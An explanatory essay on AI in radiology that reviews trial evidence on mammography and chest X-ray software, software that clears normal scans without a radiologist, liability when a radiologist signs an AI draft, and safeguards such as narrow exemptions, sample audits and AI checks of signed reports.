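Most direct comparisons come from mammography. *ESR Essentials*, recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes an experiment in which one commercial system raised radiologists' AUC from 0.87 to 0.89. (AUC is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without cancer.) Used alone on nine other datasets, the same system did better than 61% of 101 radiologists.

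Results of this kind may overstate how well the software performs. *ESR Essentials* also cites a review in which AI alone clearly outperformed radiologists in reader experiments, with an AUC of 0.87 compared with 0.81 on ordinary mammograms. In comparisons with the original readings from consecutive women in real screening programmes, the AI and the radiologists performed about equally well. Readers in an experiment know that no patient depends on their answers, and the cases are often unusually difficult.

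The Google study used the original readings of 115,973 NHS mammograms, with 39 months of follow-up. The AI alone detected 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist. Both figures are low partly because the total includes cancers diagnosed long after the mammogram. The AI wrongly flagged 5.7% of the women without cancer, compared with 4.8% for the radiologist. In a simulation where the AI replaced the second reader and one radiologist still read every mammogram, reading time fell by 32% and cancer detection rose by 17.7%.

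Comparing AI with radiologists on sensitivity alone can be misleading for chest X-rays. Vasilev and colleagues report a Danish study in which AI flagged 99.1% of abnormal X-rays, while the radiologists' reports identified only 72.3%. But the AI also flagged 72% of the normal ones. Software can reach almost any sensitivity if it raises enough false alarms, and each alarm goes to a radiologist.

Deciding whether an X-ray is abnormal is also much easier than writing the report. In *CXR-LLaVA*, radiologists judged 72.7% of one model's reports acceptable with at most minor changes, compared with 84.0% of the original reports. They considered 22% of the model's reports and 12% of the originals unacceptable. This was an early model, and AIRead has since done better than radiologists in the Seoul comparison. But no large trial seems to have compared AI alone, radiologists alone and radiologists with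 AI on complete reports.

### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Autonomous reporting software scores each X-ray for how likely it is to show anything abnormal. If the score falls below a threshold, the software issues a normal report. All other X-rays go to a radiologist. With a lower threshold, the software misses fewer abnormalities but sends more X-rays to radiologists.

RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays* describes a test of an AI tool at several thresholds on 1,961 patients from four Danish hospitals. With a sensitivity of at least 98%, the AI could clear 24.5% to 52.7% of the unremarkable X-rays, depending on the threshold. At the loosest threshold, it would have cleared about 385 unremarkable X-rays and about 25 that showed something. It made fewer critical misses than the radiologists had in their original reports, but its mistakes were more severe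 on average. Louis Plesner, who led the study, thinks they were more severe because radiologists take the patient's situation into account. He concludes that software has to be more sensitive than a radiologist before it can safely report alone.

The review by Vasilev and colleagues has much larger numbers. The last two columns of the table are calculated from its counts, most of which the reviewers had to reconstruct from published accuracy figures.

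| Where | X-rays | Cleared by AI | Abnormal X-rays among 1,000 cleared | Share of all abnormal X-rays missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow, preventive check-ups | 575,549 | 55% | 0.9 | 0.1% |
| United Arab Emirates, visa screening | 1,309,443 | 72% | 0.8 | 4% |
| India, several sites | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 1.0 | 33% |
| Denmark, hospital patients | 1,529 | 9% | 77 | 1% |

The Indian software missed a third of all the abnormal X-rays. Only one in 1,000 of the X-rays it cleared was abnormal, but abnormal X-rays were rare in that study. Only three in every 1,000 people had one, so software that called everybody normal would have been wrong just three times per 1,000. The Danish software missed very little, but most of the patients had something wrong with them, so misses made up a larger share of the small group it cleared. An exemption that is safe for healthy people at a check-up may therefore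 be unsafe in a hospital.

The Moscow programme is the only one in the review that reported actual savings, with costs falling by 43.7% over five months. Its accuracy figures are harder to trust, because the reconstructed counts include no false alarms and 45% of the check-ups are classed as abnormal, compared with the review's usual range of 1–20%. Perhaps every X-ray the AI flagged was counted as truly abnormal. Vasilev and colleagues, most of whom work for the Moscow health department's research centre, conclude that such software is ready for clinical use, even though they rate the certainty of the evidence as low.

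*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleaner test, a year-long silent trial at five NHS hospital sites. The software ran on real patients' scans, but nobody acted on its output. It called 12,422 of the 63,083 chest X-rays normal, and experts found clinically significant misses in 31 of those. The researchers give the miss rate as 0.05%, but this divides by all the X-rays, including the 80% that the software would have passed to a radiologist. Among those it called normal, the rate was 0.25%, or one in 400. The researchers looked for misses where the software and the radiologist's report disagreed, so the 31 don't include anything that both overlooked.

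Some clinics already use autonomous software. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has European certification for clearing normal chest X-rays, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*. Kaunas City Polyclinic in Lithuania uses it for preventive check-ups of employees, drivers and people going to work abroad (AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*). Oxipit says its software reports up to 80% of routine healthy chest X-rays at one clinic. It also announced a pilot in Norway in June 2025. These company statements don't include a miss rate.

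In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received the first European certification for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist. But according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, the company's main evidence comes from a study in which radiologists still read the mammograms and chose when to use the AI. In that study of 463,094 German women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it.

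### Fewer readers in Swedish breast screening

The best evidence that screening programmes can safely use less of radiologists' time comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women to either screening with AI or standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram.

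In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
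| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are cancers doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They were the trial's main outcome because they include cancers that the readers missed. The researchers decided beforehand that the AI arrangement would pass if it raised the rate of interval cancers by less than 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower, and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. The arrangement passed because that whole range is below the 20% limit, but the trial doesn't show that it reduces interval cancers. Sánchez adds that reading workload fell by about 44%, and that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused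 harm.

The trial strongly supports reducing two human readings to one, but its support for reducing one to none is much weaker, because a radiologist looked at every mammogram, including those the software rated lowest-risk. The trial also can't separate the effect of sorting the mammograms from that of marking suspicious areas.

*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a retrospective Norwegian study, which estimated that sending radiologists only the examinations with high AI scores could cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had detected. If one radiologist still read every examination, the workload in a double-reading programme could fall by at most half, so a 70% cut means that many examinations would have no human reader. Nobody has tested this approach in a randomised trial on the scale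 of MASAI.

### Who is liable when a signed draft is wrong?

The radiologist who signed the report is the obvious person to sue, usually along with her hospital or practice. In a typical negligence claim, the patient has to show that the radiologist's work fell below the standard of a competent colleague and that this caused the harm. Saying that the software wrote a faulty sentence would not help her much, because she adopted it by signing. Nash and colleagues note that the instructions for commercial radiology AI typically make the clinician responsible for every resulting decision.

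A patient may also have a claim against the manufacturer if the software was defective. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software. But a manufacturer can respond that its software produces drafts for a qualified person to check. It is unclear how courts would divide the blame. Nash and colleagues find no established framework for AI errors and expect future court cases to settle much of this.

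Critics object that a signature can shift blame without making anyone safer. Suppose a hospital gives a radiologist 1,000 drafts, 50 of which have an important error, and so little time that she catches only five of the errors. The other 45 patients are no better off for her review, but their reports now carry her signature. The AI company determined the error rate and the hospital determined the pace, yet the radiologist is the easiest person to blame. Mock jurors judged a radiologist less harshly when she had read the scan twice, even though the patient's injury was the same.

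Supporters of signatures can reply that personal liability gives radiologists a reason to refuse an unsafe pace and gives patients somebody to ask for an explanation. That works only if radiologists can slow their pace or reject the software. It would be fairer to hold each party responsible for what it controls. The hospital would answer for inadequate reading time, the manufacturer for known errors it didn't disclose, and the radiologist for carelessness when she had a proper chance to check.

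If no radiologist reviews the report, the usual instructions make little sense. According to Nash and colleagues, some people would then hold the manufacturer responsible, and others the hospital that chose the software. Responsibility is unsettled here too, but a company that sells software to work alone can't easily say that a clinician should have caught the mistake.

### Rules between all and none

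A health service could exempt only a narrow class of examinations, such as chest X-rays of adults at routine check-ups who have no symptoms. Someone would first have to define "normal". Nash and colleagues point out that studies disagree about this, for example on whether harmless chronic changes count. They also note that in an older patient with chronic lung disease or recent surgery, some changes may be expected that would look abnormal in anyone else. The exemption should apply to a particular use, because the AI's misses depend so much on the patients.

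It should also apply to a particular version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of one mammography system. The newer one gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers detected at screening, and the older one to 87.1%. This update was an improvement, but the next one might not be. In either case, a hospital couldn't assume that its old threshold still had the same effect.

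The FDA already gave such narrow permission in 2018, when it authorised software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a specialist. In the main trial, which Sánchez describes, the software had 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity in 900 people with diabetes. It answers one question about one group of patients, so researchers could measure its errors fairly completely.

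Even within an exempt class, the software should be able to decline to report a case. Gitau argues that a model should do this when it is unsure and refer the case to an expert. This doesn't help when the model is confidently wrong, so a hospital would also need to audit unreviewed reports. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists could read a random sample of the X-rays the AI has cleared.

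The sample would have to be large. Suppose a hospital's software clears 10,000 X-rays a year and makes an important miss in one in 400, as in the NHS trial. A 5% audit would cover 500 X-rays and find one or two misses on average. If the miss rate doubled, the audit would find two or three, too small a difference to notice. To detect a doubling reliably, radiologists would have to reread roughly 4,000 of the 10,000, and the hospital would lose much of the time it hoped to save. Several hospitals could pool their audits if they used the same software version on similar patients.

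Vara also monitors each site continuously. Its system tracks changes in equipment, cancer detection and recall rates, and returns the site to full radiologist reading if any of these moves outside set limits. This should catch a sudden failure, such as the software misreading images from a new mammography machine. It may be slower to catch a few missed rare cancers, which would barely change the detection rate. The company doesn't expect screening programmes to adopt autonomous reporting immediately.

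Another option is to let doctors act before the radiologist's review, which still takes place. *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences* describes a clinic in Singapore where the doctor can look at an X-ray that the AI classifies as normal and treat the patient straight away. A radiologist reports it by the next day. X-rays classified as abnormal get a radiologist's report the same day, and a doctor who is unsure about a "normal" one can also request an early report. This removes most of the delay but saves no radiologist time. It also gives the clinic an ongoing record of how often the AI was wrong, which the clinic would need before considering an exemption from review.

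Vasilev and colleagues propose having two independent AI products check each image and sending it to a radiologist if either finds something. They estimate that this would still save 40.4% of the cost and expect it to eliminate clinically significant errors. That seems too optimistic, because the two products will probably tend to miss the same abnormalities. A faint nodule behind the heart, for example, is difficult for any software. If each product misses one abnormality in 100, both will miss only one in 10,000 if their mistakes are unrelated, but more if they tend to miss the same ones.

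A hospital can also have the radiologist report first and then use AI to check the signed report. ESR's *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs* describes a system that did this for 25,104 X-rays. Radiologists confirmed relevant missed findings in 0.1% of them, or about 25 patients, including some with lung nodules or a pneumothorax. With this order, the AI can't influence the first reading, but the radiologist has to write the report without a draft.
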